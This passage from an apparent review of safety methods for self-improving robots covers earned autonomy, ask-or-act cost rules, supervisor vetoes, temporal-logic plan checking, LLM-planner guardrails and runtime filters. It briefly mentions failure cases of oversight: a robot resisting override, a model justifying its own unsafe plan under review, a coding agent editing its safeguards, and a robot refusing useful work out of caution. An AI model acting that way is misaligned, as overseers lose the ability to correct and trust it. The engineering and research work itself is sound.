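| No autonomy | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
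| Verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | none | none |
| Supervised | none | 50.0% | none | none |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

The robot needed about 275 pieces of feedback to reach nearly the best level in every situation it still met, and about 375 when it made random deliveries all over the campus. A simulated car learning to pass an obstacle in its lane got close to 90% of situations right with fewer than 60 pieces of feedback. Basich and colleagues left for later work trials in a real car with human supervisors.

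Competence in this sense depends on both the robot and its supervisor. A supervisor who underrates the robot permanently limits its autonomy. By the same logic, a supervisor who approves bad actions teaches the robot that it needs less help than it does. The robot's perception matters too. If it can open push doors but not pull doors, and can't tell them apart, even a perfectly consistent supervisor's feedback will look random to it, and it will end up with less autonomy than it could have had.

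For a robot that keeps learning, the condition least likely to hold is that the supervisor's reactions stay stable. Basich and colleagues say that these reactions settle down as long as the robot's underlying capabilities stay fixed, but continual learning changes those capabilities. The problem is worse once the robot works unsupervised, because it then gets no feedback. If an update makes it clumsier with doors, no supervisor will override it, so it won't return to a lower level of autonomy.

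Basich (2020), in *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy*, suggests lowering the level of autonomy in every situation that an update affects, so that the robot has to earn it back. Those situations are hard to identify. Replaying old recordings through the new program, as in the earlier calculation of $d$, would identify some of them, but only ones the robot has already recorded.

### What a question is worth

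For a single action, the choice between asking and acting comes down to one comparison. Let $p$ be the probability that the action fails, $F$ the cost of a failure, and $c$ the cost of asking. Acting costs $pF$ on average. If the person catches every failure in advance, asking costs only $c$. The robot should therefore ask when

$$pF>c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{c}{F}$$

Suppose asking costs 2, in dollars or any other unit.

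| | 5% failure rate | 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failure costs 100 | Expected loss 5, so ask | Expected loss 1, so act |
| Failure costs 10,000 | Expected loss 500, so ask | Expected loss 100, so ask |

The threshold failure rate is 2% in the top row and 0.02% in the bottom row. A robot reliable enough to put away plastic cups on its own may still need to ask before it carries a pan of hot oil.

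People miss some failures. If the person catches a share $r$ of them, the expected loss with asking is $c+(1-r)pF$, so asking is better than acting without asking only when $rpF>c$. If an interruption counts as a loss of 2, a failure counts as a loss of 100, and 5% of actions fail, the person has to catch more than 40% of the failures. If a failure counts as a loss of 10,000 and the person catches 90% of them, asking cuts the expected loss from 500 to 52 per action. That is still a lot, and it may be sensible to keep the robot away from that job.

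### When the robot's estimate is wrong

The rule depends on $p$, which the robot has to estimate from experience, and that estimate can be wrong. RAX's drawer program never failed in 50 standard scenes but always failed once the cabinet had moved. A common way to estimate a failure rate from a clean record is to add one imaginary failure and one imaginary success, which here gives $1/52$, or 1.9%. With the costs in the top row of the table, that is just below the threshold, so the robot would act without asking. Its failures in the 50 scenes with the moved cabinet would cost 5,000. Asking every time would cost 100, if the person spotted the problem.

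Asking too often does much less harm than asking too rarely. A robot that asks unnecessarily wastes at most $c$ per action, while an overconfident one loses $pF-c$, which grows with the stakes. A robot in an unfamiliar place should therefore assume a higher failure rate than its record suggests. This helps only if the robot detects that the place is unfamiliar, which the drawer program did not check.

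Researchers can test whether a robot's uncertainty predicts its failures. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares a policy's average uncertainty on each task with its success rate over repeated runs, including runs with reworded instructions. Its main measure is a rank correlation, which reaches $-1$ if success always falls as uncertainty rises. This test is useful, but it checks only whether the policy ranks tasks correctly. A robot that estimated every failure rate at a tenth of its true value could still score $-1$, and it would act in many cases where it should ask.

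Another approach uses data to set the threshold for asking. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the robot keeps a set of plausible options and asks a person when more than one remains. The researchers tuned the size of the set on 80 examples, aiming for 85% reliability, and then tested it on 40 more from the same distribution. This test doesn't show how well the robot would do in a house unlike any of the examples.

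People are also hard to predict. In *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation*, Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026) warn that a robot sharing a workspace has to guess from a partial view what a person is doing, and that an overconfident early guess can make it act unsafely.

### A teacher with a veto

If the robot can't judge its own reliability, a person can check every action before it happens. Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues tried this in two British primary schools with a method called SPARC, described in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*. The robot starts with no behaviour, and a teacher picks its actions on a tablet. The software learns from these choices and begins to propose actions. The teacher can cancel a proposal or choose another action. If she does neither, the robot goes ahead after a short delay, which is level 6 on the 1978 scale.

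A small humanoid robot helped children aged 8 to 10 play a game about food chains, in which they had to keep animals alive by working out what each one eats. The robot had 655 possible actions, such as encouraging the child or moving an animal closer to its food. Of the 75 children, 25 played with a passive robot, 25 with a supervised robot, and 25 with a robot acting alone on what it had learned. One psychology PhD student supervised all the sessions in the supervised group.

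After a little over three hours of teaching, the robot used only actions that the teacher had demonstrated, with similar timing but in different proportions. Children with the supervised or autonomous robot found more correct pairs of animal and food than children with the passive one. Senft's 2018 thesis, *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision*, reports a 10 to 30% improvement in game measures. But the children didn't learn meaningfully more. Normalised gains on the knowledge test were 0.12 with the passive robot, 0.11 with the supervised one and 0.14 with the autonomous one.

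The veto kept the robot's behaviour acceptable from the first child onward, but it did not reduce the teacher's work, which was the other main aim. The numbers of proposals she accepted, proposals she rejected, and actions she started herself stayed roughly constant across all 25 children. She felt that the job got easier, but according to her diary, the robot proposed actions too often for her to judge each one properly. By the third session she was "skipping/cancelling all in order to avoid inappropriate suggestions". Ten sessions later, she noted that she had been skipping good suggestions out of habit. These results come from only one teacher, and another might have trusted the robot sooner.

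The robot both acted on her mistakes and learned from them. *From Evaluating to Teaching* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues) reports that she could delete a wrong example from the robot's memory, but that the team had no plan for repairing the effect on the child. The paper also points out that some actions can't wait for a veto. A car that must brake for an obstacle has no time to ask first, and braking for no reason is dangerous too.

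### What people want at home

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people how much control they would want over a household robot. They watched a 90-second video of a wheeled, one-armed robot, then read about four versions of it. One was fully autonomous, one learned from the user's demonstrations, one had a remote operator employed by a third party, and one moved only under the user's direct control. For each version, participants answered six questions about how much in control they would feel, on a scale from 1 to 5.

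In a statistical model of the answers, direct control scored 3.4, the robot that users taught themselves scored 2.5, and full autonomy scored 1.5. Autonomous action by itself lowered the score by 0.87, while third-party involvement lowered it by 2.00. The two effects overlap, so a robot with both scores about 1.9 lower. A remote operator scored 1.4 among users in general and 2.6 among users who trusted the operator.

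Preferences also depended on the job. For watering plants and fetching the mail, people mostly wanted one of the two robots that act by themselves. For feeding the dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, direct control was the most common first choice. For fetching medicine or making a snack for a child with allergies, direct control was the overwhelming favorite, and full autonomy came last. These preferences roughly match what the ask-or-act rule recommends as the consequences of failure get worse.

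The sample was small, mostly young women recruited at an American university, who judged descriptions of robots they had never used. Only the user-taught robot was described as letting users take over with a controller, so some of the difference may come from that override. It is also unclear where a robot that rewrites its own programs would fall, since after a few months its behaviour would not be quite what the user had taught it.

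People can also want control without being good at it. Some participants ranked direct control lower because they doubted their ability to steer the robot.

### Tired and trusting supervisors

A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day can't ask a person to approve each one. At five seconds per answer, the approvals would take nearly 14 hours. If the robot asks about only 1% of its movements, the person spends about eight minutes a day answering 100 questions, which is manageable.

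But a supervisor gets little practice at saying no when the robot rarely proposes anything bad. If one proposal in 1,000 is bad, someone who gets 100 questions a day will see a bad one about every ten days, and could approve the rest without looking and be right. For a supervisor who does this, $r$ is close to zero, and the questions take time but prevent almost nothing. The engineering reference PetroWiki tells designers to assume that operators will come to rely on reliable automation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists over-reliance as a risk even for agents at level 1 of autonomy. Bystanders may be affected too. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less likely to swerve out of the way of an autonomous robot than of one that somebody was steering.

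SPARC's teacher had the opposite problem, since she never fully trusted the robot and cancelled good proposals. Under either design, an exhausted supervisor stops judging individual cases. With a veto, a missed proposal goes ahead. With approval, it waits, which is safer unless waiting is itself dangerous, as it is for a car halfway past an obstacle in the oncoming lane. Basich and colleagues therefore had their simulated car ask before it pulled out and rely on the driver's override after that. (Whether a learning robot has any reason to resist an override is a separate problem.)

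Designers have long tried to keep operators alert by giving them part of the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved, so that they understand the situation when they have to step in. An owner could also measure $r$ directly by mixing a few deliberately bad proposals with real ones and counting how many of the bad ones the supervisor stops.

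It also helps if the robot asks about units larger than a single movement, such as whole programs, because the supervisor then has a few long decisions to make instead of thousands of short ones.

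## Can a robot's plan or program be checked before it runs?

Software can do part of the checking for a supervisor who approves whole programs before the robot moves. If a plan has a limited number of steps and branches, a computer can follow every course the plan could take and check each one against a written safety rule. If the plan passes, this proves that it follows the rule even in cases nobody has tried, which a clean test record can't do. But the proof depends on the rule being right and on the robot having correct information about the room.

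### Conditions that a plan must not disturb

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how a machine that plans its own actions could follow orders without doing harm. The title refers to the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. In one example, a construction robot follows an order to fill a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

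They proposed giving the planner two kinds of constraint. The first, "dont-disturb", names a condition $C$ that no step may make false if it was true at the start. If $W_0$ is the state of the world at the start and $W_j$ is its state after step $j$, then

$$\text{if } W_0\models C,\ \text{ then } W_j\models C \text{ for every step } j$$

where $W\models C$ means that $C$ is true in $W$. The second kind, "restore", allows the condition to become false along the way, but it has to be true again at the end, unless the order itself requires otherwise. A robot may open a drawer to get a spoon, for instance, but then has to close it.

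Dont-disturb constraints take priority over orders, and orders take priority over restore constraints. The planner therefore rejects an order if the only way to carry it out breaks a dont-disturb constraint, but it will break a restore constraint, for example by leaving a drawer open, if there is no other way to carry out the order.

Dont-disturb constraints don't require a robot to fix what was already wrong when it got the order. They can therefore never contradict each other, since a robot that does nothing satisfies all of them.

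Before the planner adds an action, it checks the action's effects against every constraint. Suppose one constraint is "the pot has its lid on, or it is empty". Removing the lid makes the first half false, so it breaks the constraint unless the pot is empty. The planner has four possible responses.

| Response | When it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | The lid was already off |
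| Confront | The effect occurs only under a condition that the planner can prevent | Tilting the pot knocks off an unlatched lid, so latch the lid first |
| Evade | The planner can make another part of the constraint true | Empty the pot before taking off the lid |
| Refuse | Always | Drop the action and look for another way |

Each comparison is quick, although the planner may have to search much longer for a safe plan, and may never find one.

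The method assumes that the planner has all the relevant information about the starting state, that only the robot changes the world, and that each action has exactly the effects in its description. The first two assumptions fail in a kitchen with a child in it, and the third fails if the robot sometimes drops things. The third is also a problem for a robot that learns, because someone has to describe the effects of each new skill correctly before the planner can check plans that use it.

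### Which learning steps keep a proof valid

In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory studied what happens to a proof when the robot later changes its plan. The paper's example is a planetary mission with three machines. A far rover collects samples, a second rover carries them to a lander, and the lander transmits data to Earth.

Each machine follows a finite-state plan, which consists of a fixed set of states, such as "collecting" and "delivering", and transitions between them. The rovers have two states each and the lander has three, so there are $2\times2\times3=12$ combinations. A model checker, which is a program that searches every state the machines can reach, confirmed that two rules held:

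- The second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting.
- If the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives.

Gordon then asked which changes to a plan could break such rules. Let $\mathcal{L}(S)$ be the set of all action sequences that plan $S$ allows. The plan satisfies a rule if every sequence in that set does. Suppose learning changes $S$ into $S'$ by only removing possibilities, so that

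$$\mathcal{L}(S')\subseteq\mathcal{L}(S)$$

If the robot deletes an option from a checked plan, the rule still holds, because the checker has already covered every sequence that remains. For example, if the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes "transmit" from its options, nobody needs to check the plan again. The learner must still check that the smaller plan is useful, since even a plan that allows no actions would follow the rule. Adding an option, however, can create sequences nobody has checked.

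Some learning steps redirect a transition instead of adding or removing one. For example, a rover that used to leave a state when it received a certain signal might now stay there. This doesn't make any new action possible, so a "never" rule still holds. But the rover might stay there forever, which can break an "eventually" rule. If several machines keep separate plans, redirecting a transition in one plan can also create new combinations of states, so even a "never" rule needs checking again.

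| Learning step | "Never" rule, one plan | "Eventually" rule, one plan | Either rule, separate plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or narrow a transition | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Redirect to the same state, or along an existing transition | Safe | Re-check | Re-check |
| Redirect along a new transition | Re-check | Re-check | Re-check |
| Add or widen a transition | Re-check | Re-check | Re-check |

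The limits that RAX's agent put on its own movements after its accidents belong in the first row, because a restriction like this can't break a "never" rule that has already been proved. The new detector in the cup game belongs in the last row because it let the program continue in a situation where it used to stop.

When a plan needs checking again, the checker can save time by starting from the part that changed. Gordon tested this on randomly generated plans for three machines with 45 states each, which makes 91,125 possible combinations of states. The table gives average times over 30 runs on a workstation of the time.

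| Change | Rule | Full re-check | Incremental re-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one transition | "Never" | 0.40 s | 0.002 s |
| Any one transition | "Eventually" | 0.77 s | 0.09 s |
| Widening a transition | "Never" | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s |
| Widening a transition, general method | "Eventually" | 48 min | 40 min |
| Widening a transition, specialised method | "Eventually" | 48 min | 0.000006 s |

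In the last row, the specialised method is about half a billion times faster because it checks only the transition that changed and doesn't search the plan. It rejects the change if the newly allowed action could trigger an obligation, as the far rover's delivery does, or if the old actions on that transition fulfilled an obligation and the new one doesn't.

This method never approves a change that breaks the rule, but half of its verdicts in these tests were false alarms, as were a third of its verdicts on smaller plans with 25 states per machine. A false alarm makes the robot give up a harmless improvement, though it can test another almost immediately. The general method was only about 16% faster than a full re-check, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Both were slow because the widened plans contained more than 12,000 violations on average, and each violation set off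 another search.

Gordon's method doesn't handle probabilities or deadlines, so a lander that received its samples after ten years would still satisfy the "eventually" rule. A finite-state plan also leaves out much of what a robot learns, such as RAX's deeper grasp on the chair. If the plan had a single state called "grasp the chair", that edit wouldn't change any state or transition, so the old proof would still hold but give no information about the new grasp.

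### A kitchen plan in temporal logic

Gordon's rules are examples of linear temporal logic, which adds a few symbols about time to ordinary logic. The symbol $\Box$ means "always", $\Diamond$ means "eventually", and $\mathcal{U}$ means "until". The rule "always, if holding a knife, then not near a person" becomes

$$\Box(\text{knife}\rightarrow\neg\text{near})$$

where the arrow means "implies" and $\neg$ means "not". Software can turn this formula into a small state machine with two states, "OK" and "violated". The machine starts in "OK". If the robot is ever holding a knife and near a person at the same time, the machine moves to "violated" and stays there.

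Suppose a two-armed robot must cut up an apple at the counter and take it to someone at the table. A language model proposes four steps, and the checker works out which facts will be true after each one.

| Step | Holding a knife | Near a person | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up the knife | Yes | No | OK |
| 2. Cut the apple onto a plate | Yes | No | OK |
| 3. Carry the plate to the table | Yes | Yes | Violated |
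| 4. Return and put the knife in the rack | No | No | Violated |

The checker finds the violation at step 3, before the robot has moved. The repair is to put the knife in the rack before carrying the plate to the table. In the new order, the robot is near a person only after letting go of the knife, so the machine stays in "OK" throughout.

Other rules need the checker to remember earlier steps. "Don't pick up the pie until the fish is in the fridge" becomes $\neg\text{holding pie}\ \mathcal{U}\ \text{fish in fridge}$. "If you open the fridge, close it later" becomes $\Box(\text{open}\rightarrow\Diamond\,\text{closed})$. The checker can judge this rule only when the plan ends, because until then the robot could still close the fridge.

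The check in the table covers only the moments between steps. If the knife rack is on the far side of the room, the robot might walk past somebody on the way to it, and none of the four rows would include that moment. Signal temporal logic addresses this with rules about measured quantities over time, such as "whenever the robot holds a knife, it is more than one metre from every person". *EvoPlan* (2026) checks the list of steps and also applies such rules to measured traces of the robot and its surroundings.

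### Checking plans that language models write

Few robot owners will write rules in temporal logic, so *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes software, called a "safety chip", that lets them write rules in English. The software uses a language model to translate each rule into a temporal logic formula. An expert checks the formula, and the software combines all the formulas into one state machine. A second program checks each action the planner proposes against this state machine. If the action would break a rule, the program blocks it and sends the planner the reason, and the planner proposes another action.

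The researchers tested this with GPT-4 on 20 simulated household tasks, each with one to five rules, and on a real Spot robot with up to ten rules. The figures are the percentages of runs that broke no rule.

| Test | Planner not told the rules | Rules in the prompt | Safety chip | Safety chip, expert-checked formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, moving between rooms | 38 | 56 | 84 | 100 |
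| Simulation, handling objects | 30 | 56 | 94 | 100 |
| Spot robot | not tested | 34 | not tested | 100 |

With expert-checked formulas, the planner completed 98% of the tasks in all three tests, so the safety chip did little to reduce its usefulness. Without the expert's check, mistranslated rules allowed some violations and blocked good actions, and the success rate for moving between rooms fell to 76%.

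Putting the rules in the model's prompt worked much worse as the list grew. On Spot, the planner obeyed all the rules in 75% of runs when there were fewer than five, and in none when there were more than five. With Code as Policies, the figure fell from 70% to 40%. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones would probably follow a list of ten rules better, but the separate checker's reliability doesn't depend on how well the planner follows its prompt.

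One run on a Spot robot shows how the repairs work. The robot had to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten deliberately awkward rules. The planner tried to pick up the book, but the checker blocked this because one rule required turning on the coffee machine first. After the robot shelved the book, the planner tried to finish, but the checker blocked that because the robot still had to visit the television and put some mail on an office table. It blocked a second attempt to finish because the robot had been in the hallway, which meant it had to visit a statue. In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task itself. The planner with the safety chip stopped without breaking a rule, while the other two methods kept trying and broke some rules.

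The 100% figures measure obedience to the written rules when the checker has correct information. In simulation, the checker read every object's position and state directly from the simulator. On Spot, the researchers gave the checker access to the objects' states and assumed no mechanical failures.

A fixed formula also has to name particular places and objects, and these change when the robot moves to another building. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, proposed a system called RoboGuard that writes new formulas for each place. It works in four steps:

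1. A designer writes general rules, such as "do not harm humans", and lists the functions that control the robot.
2. As the robot works, a separate language model reads the rules and the robot's current map, and writes formulas for that place. If the map shows people in one area, for instance, the formula might forbid driving there. Users' instructions never reach this model.
3. RoboGuard joins the formulas with "and", converts the result into a state machine, and runs the proposed plan through it.
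4. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out. If it fails, RoboGuard replaces it with a plan that satisfies the formulas.

Researchers tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a wheeled Jackal robot under worst-case conditions. It reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to less than 2.5%, and the robot did as well as before on safe plans.

Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the last two steps always produce a plan that satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposes. The unsafe plans that still got through therefore probably came from formulas that didn't express what the designer meant. The safety chip avoids most such errors by having an expert read every formula, which takes time whenever the rules change. RoboGuard doesn't need the expert, but it guarantees only that the plan satisfies the formulas its language model wrote.

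Both designs keep the checker separate from the planner, so the robot's planner can learn without invalidating the tests of the checker. A new skill still causes a problem, because the checker handles actions by name. If the robot learns a skill called "clear the table", somebody has to specify whether it involves holding a knife. If the agent that wrote the skill also writes this description, the same misunderstanding can affect both the skill and its description.

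Work from 2026 checks the programs themselves, not only lists of named actions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SafeGate, a system that rejects unsafe commands before a model writes code for them. It then checks the program's safety contract with a solver, a program that searches for any case in which a set of logical conditions fails. The contract lists conditions that must always hold, conditions that must hold before an action, and conditions under which the robot must abort. Another method in the survey converts generated programs into state machines, checks them, and proves that, under stated assumptions, combinations of checked programs also obey the rules. A robot with a skill library could then combine old skills without rechecking everything.

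Other researchers try to do without the expert. SELP, which the survey also covers, samples several translations of an instruction and chooses one by vote. This should remove occasional mistakes, but not one that the model makes every time. In *As You Wish* (2026), language models write both a farm robot's mission plan and the formulas for checking it, with help from the established model checker SPIN. Automating both tasks saves labour, but if both models misread the farmer's request in the same way, the wrong plan will pass the check.

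Letting a language model judge the plan without any formal checker is riskier. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a model that writes an unsafe plan can also justify it when asked to review it. The same survey describes a method in which a language model checks a few actions at a time for errors, which worked best with five actions. Checking so few actions together can catch a missing prerequisite, but it could easily miss a fridge that the robot left open ten steps earlier.

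### Rehearsal in simulation

To find out in advance whether a cup will slip out of a gripper, which a formula can't show, engineers can run the program in a physics simulator. They can vary the positions of objects from run to run and apply the safety rules to the recorded movements. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* that software can set up a simulated scene, reset it, and run many copies in parallel, whereas resetting a real room takes physical work. The 30,000 trials that would take one real arm 58 days could finish overnight on enough computers.

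These trials count only to the extent that the simulator is right. Let $p_{\text{sim}}$ be the rate of harm in simulation, and let $g$ be the share of runs in which the real robot would cause harm although its simulated copy would not. Then

$$p_{\text{real}}\le p_{\text{sim}}+g$$

More simulated runs can reduce the uncertainty about $p_{\text{sim}}$, but they can't reduce $g$, which engineers can estimate only by comparing simulated runs with real ones. If they compare 300 pairs and find no such case, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound on $g$ of 1%. The bound on the probability of real harm is then also about 1%, even after a million simulated runs without harm.

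For a single program, those 300 real runs would have given nearly the same bound without any simulator. Simulation becomes more valuable when the robot learns, because engineers may be able to reuse their estimate of $g$ for the next version of its program. They can reuse it only if the new version keeps to the kinds of movement on which they compared the simulator with reality. An estimate made when the robot only pushed boxes doesn't apply once it starts pouring water.

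Simulators tend to be wrong about things that cameras can't measure. An image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, its friction and whether anything is touching it uncertain, according to *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026). The Berkeley robot that knocked over a metal rod had this problem, and its simulation was corrected only after the accident. People are harder to simulate than objects. If the simulated person always stays in the chair, the simulation can't test what happens when somebody reaches for the apple while the robot is cutting it.

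Rehearsal can also use information that the real robot won't have. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that falls back on the simulator's internal states and contact forces when the images aren't clear enough. A robot in a real kitchen doesn't have that data, so a program that needs it to detect a failed grasp would pass the rehearsal and then miss the same failure in the kitchen. For these reasons, simulation is better for finding faults than for proving that none remain.

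### What a check before the run can't settle

A computer can check a finite plan exhaustively, but the number of states grows quickly with the number of facts involved. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a kitchen give about a billion combinations, and sixty give about a billion billion. Gordon reports that one team checked a system with $10^{120}$ states using techniques that handle large groups of states together, but many such techniques work only for certain kinds of system.

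For programs in a general language such as Python, no method can answer every question about what a program will do. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever swing the robot's arm. It could then check a program that runs a calculation without moving the arm, then swings the arm. That program swings the arm only if the calculation finishes, so the checker could determine whether any calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all calculations.

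This result doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular program. A checker can return "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and the owner can refuse to run any program marked "don't know". Designers can also require robot programs to be easy to check, for example by limiting how many times each loop may repeat. Some methods in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* have the language model write proof notes alongside its code, including the conditions that must hold before and after each part. A verifier called Dafny then checks the code against these notes before the code can run. These restrictions rule out some useful programs, which seems acceptable for a robot that could hurt someone.

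A more serious difficulty is that the formula contains words like "near". Somebody has to choose a distance, and the robot has to measure it. Suppose a robot is about to carry a knife towards somebody 20 times a day, and its detector misses the person 1 time in 100. The robot will break the rule about once every five days, even though its plan passed the check each time.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues make a similar criticism of robot programs that accept a detector's output without checking it. Errors in such programs add up. If each of a task's ten steps is right 98% of the time, all ten are right only about 82% of the time. The paper also cites tests in which models that answer questions about images scored close to chance on depth and spatial relations. A depth camera, which measures distance directly, is a better basis for judging whether something is "near" than a model's answer about a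 photograph. But even a perfect measurement goes out of date if somebody walks into the kitchen after the check, so the robot also needs safeguards while it moves.

The list of rules will be incomplete too. The kitchen rule covers a knife in the robot's hand, but not scissors, a pan of hot oil, or a knife lying on a plate the robot is carrying. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, describe the usual trade-off, in which a safeguard either covers many situations but enforces its limits weakly, or enforces a few limits strongly. "Do not harm humans" covers scissors and hot oil, but a computer can't check it until something turns it into specific conditions. RoboGuard does this with a language model, which may include hot oil in the conditions but isn't guaranteed to.

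Designers can avoid part of this problem by listing what the robot may do instead of everything it must not do. RAX's workspace limits, for example, let the arm move only inside a defined region, so nobody has to list the objects outside it. The method helps less inside the region, where the robot has to handle things to be useful.

Asimov's first law also forbids a robot to let somebody come to harm through inaction, and rules of this kind are harder still. Weld and Etzioni considered extending their constraints to cover other people's actions, but expected users to find such a robot extremely annoying. They also warned that a robot with incomplete information might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

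People could try to cover these gaps by reading the program. A reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour would need five hours for RAX's 1,500-line air-fryer program, and would then have to work out what each revision changed. Programs can also grow much longer as an agent keeps revising them. Even a reviewer who reads every line may not be able to predict what the program will do. The plans for Gordon's rovers and lander fit into three small diagrams with seven states in total, but Gordon expected that most readers couldn't tell by looking at them whether the two rules held.

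It is therefore usually better for people to review the rules and for software to check the program against them. The rules are much shorter than the program, and they can stay the same when the robot rewrites its code. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that even experts find it easier to verify a formula than to write one. But the reviewer still has to know the logic the formula is written in, and most people who will live with a robot don't. A worked example, such as the four-step apple plan with the violation marked at step 3, may be more useful to them than the formula.

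## What can block a dangerous movement as it happens?

If somebody walks into the kitchen after a plan has passed its check, the robot needs a safeguard that works while it is moving. A runtime filter inspects each command as the robot acts and blocks or alters the unsafe ones.

The learned program proposes a command, such as "move the hand left at half a metre per second". A much simpler filter, which engineers have tested or proved correct, then lets the command through, changes it or replaces it, so nobody has to trust the learned program. Ramnauth and colleagues point out that the filter acts before the movement starts and works the same way however engineers trained the program. The program can therefore change every night without any change to the filter. But the filter relies on assumptions about the robot's body and the room, and learning can make those assumptions false.

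The filter can be simple because its job is simple. RAX's air-fryer program has about 1,500 lines, but the filter needs only a distance, a speed and one formula to stop an arm before it hits somebody. *S3A* (2012) calls this "using simplicity to control complexity".

### Simplex: a backup controller takes over

The Simplex architecture combines a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified with a backup controller that engineers trust, and a decision module switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers during operation, so it suits a robot whose program keeps changing. They have since used it in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025)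 applies it to controllers that learn by trial and error.

The decision module has to act before the robot reaches the limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint, and recoverable if the backup controller can keep the robot within the constraints from then on. A robot hand can be in an admissible state but already moving too fast to stop in time.

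Suppose an arm moves straight towards a person at $v=1$ m/s, can brake at $b=2$ m/s², and must stay 0.10 m away. Its braking distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2b}=\frac{1}{4}=0.25\text{ m}$$

so braking must start when the hand is 0.35 m from the person. At 0.20 m the state is still admissible, but it stopped being recoverable 15 cm earlier.

The 0.35 m figure assumes that the system reacts instantly and the person stands still. If the decision module checks the distance ten times a second, the arm can travel 0.10 m between checks, so the threshold rises to 0.45 m. If the person may also walk towards the arm at 1 m/s, they cover 0.60 m during the 0.1 seconds between checks and the 0.5 seconds of braking, and the threshold becomes 1.05 m. At a shared table, the arm could hardly ever move at full speed. If the arm moves at 0.25 m/s, the threshold falls to about 0.37 m, which is why robots near people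 usually have to be slow.

Braking isn't always a safe backup. A walking robot that cuts power to its motors falls over, and an arm that stops hard while holding a pan of soup may scald someone. Designers therefore need a different backup, and a different rule for switching to it, for each use. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an alternative that doesn't depend on verifying the backup controller in advance. The computer stores a recently computed safe trajectory that the robot can switch to at any time. Before allowing a new command, the computer can look for a safe way to stop from wherever that command would lead, and refuse it if there is none to be found.

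*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) names two main problems with Simplex: the switching rule is hard to design, and the handover is abrupt. Its remedy is to mix the two controllers' commands and shift the weights gradually:

$$u=W_1u_{\text{learned}}+W_2u_{\text{backup}}$$

Ordinary Simplex switches abruptly from $W_1=1,\ W_2=0$ to $W_1=0,\ W_2=1$. Mixing the two commands is gentler but needs a longer stopping distance. An equal mix of "keep going" and "brake at 2 m/s²" brakes at only 1 m/s², so the arm needs 0.50 m to stop and has to start braking 0.60 m from the person.

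The choice of computer that runs the safeguard also matters. The design in *S3A* puts the backup controller and decision module on a dedicated chip, separate from the processor that runs the complex controller, to protect them from malware. The same separation would help protect a safeguard from a coding agent, which may be able to edit any file on the main computer.

### Shielding: trial and error without the worst errors

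In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions and learns from rewards, so it will try some bad actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) adds a shield that stops the learner from breaking a rule written in temporal logic. Software builds the shield from the rule and a rough model of the surroundings.

Suppose a delivery robot works in a corridor that ends in a staircase. The corridor is divided into squares numbered by their distance from the stairs, which begin at square 0. At each step the robot can wait, roll one square or dash two squares, but after a dash it slides one more square before it can do anything else. The rule is that the robot must never reach square 0.

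The software works backwards from the accident to find the unsafe states. It marks square 0 as unsafe, then marks every state from which the robot can't avoid a marked state, such as "sliding on square 1", and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield removes every action that leads to a marked state, so the robot may dash only from square 4 or farther, and on square 1 it can't roll towards the stairs. A filter that checked only where each action ends would allow a dash from square 3, because the dash ends on square 1, and the robot would then slide down the stairs.

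The learner picks from the remaining actions. Because the shield depends only on the rule, the model and the learner's inputs and outputs, it doesn't need to change when the learning algorithm does. In most of the paper's experiments the shield also improved learning, perhaps because the learner wasted fewer attempts on disasters.

The main drawback is that somebody has to supply the model of when each action is unsafe. The paper argues that this is unavoidable if the allowed actions depend on the surroundings. If a cleaner waxes the corridor so that the robot slides two squares after a dash, the shield will still use the old model and allow a dash from square 4, and the robot will fall.

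The robot also needs its shield after training, because a learner that has never experienced the stairs may have no reason to avoid them. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Improves the Robot?* that taking the shield away after training removes its direct protection.

### Barrier functions: the smallest safe change

A shield of this kind chooses from a list of actions, but a robot arm can move at any speed in between. Control barrier functions handle such continuous commands. An engineer writes a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state $x$, which includes its position and speed, so that the safe states are exactly those with

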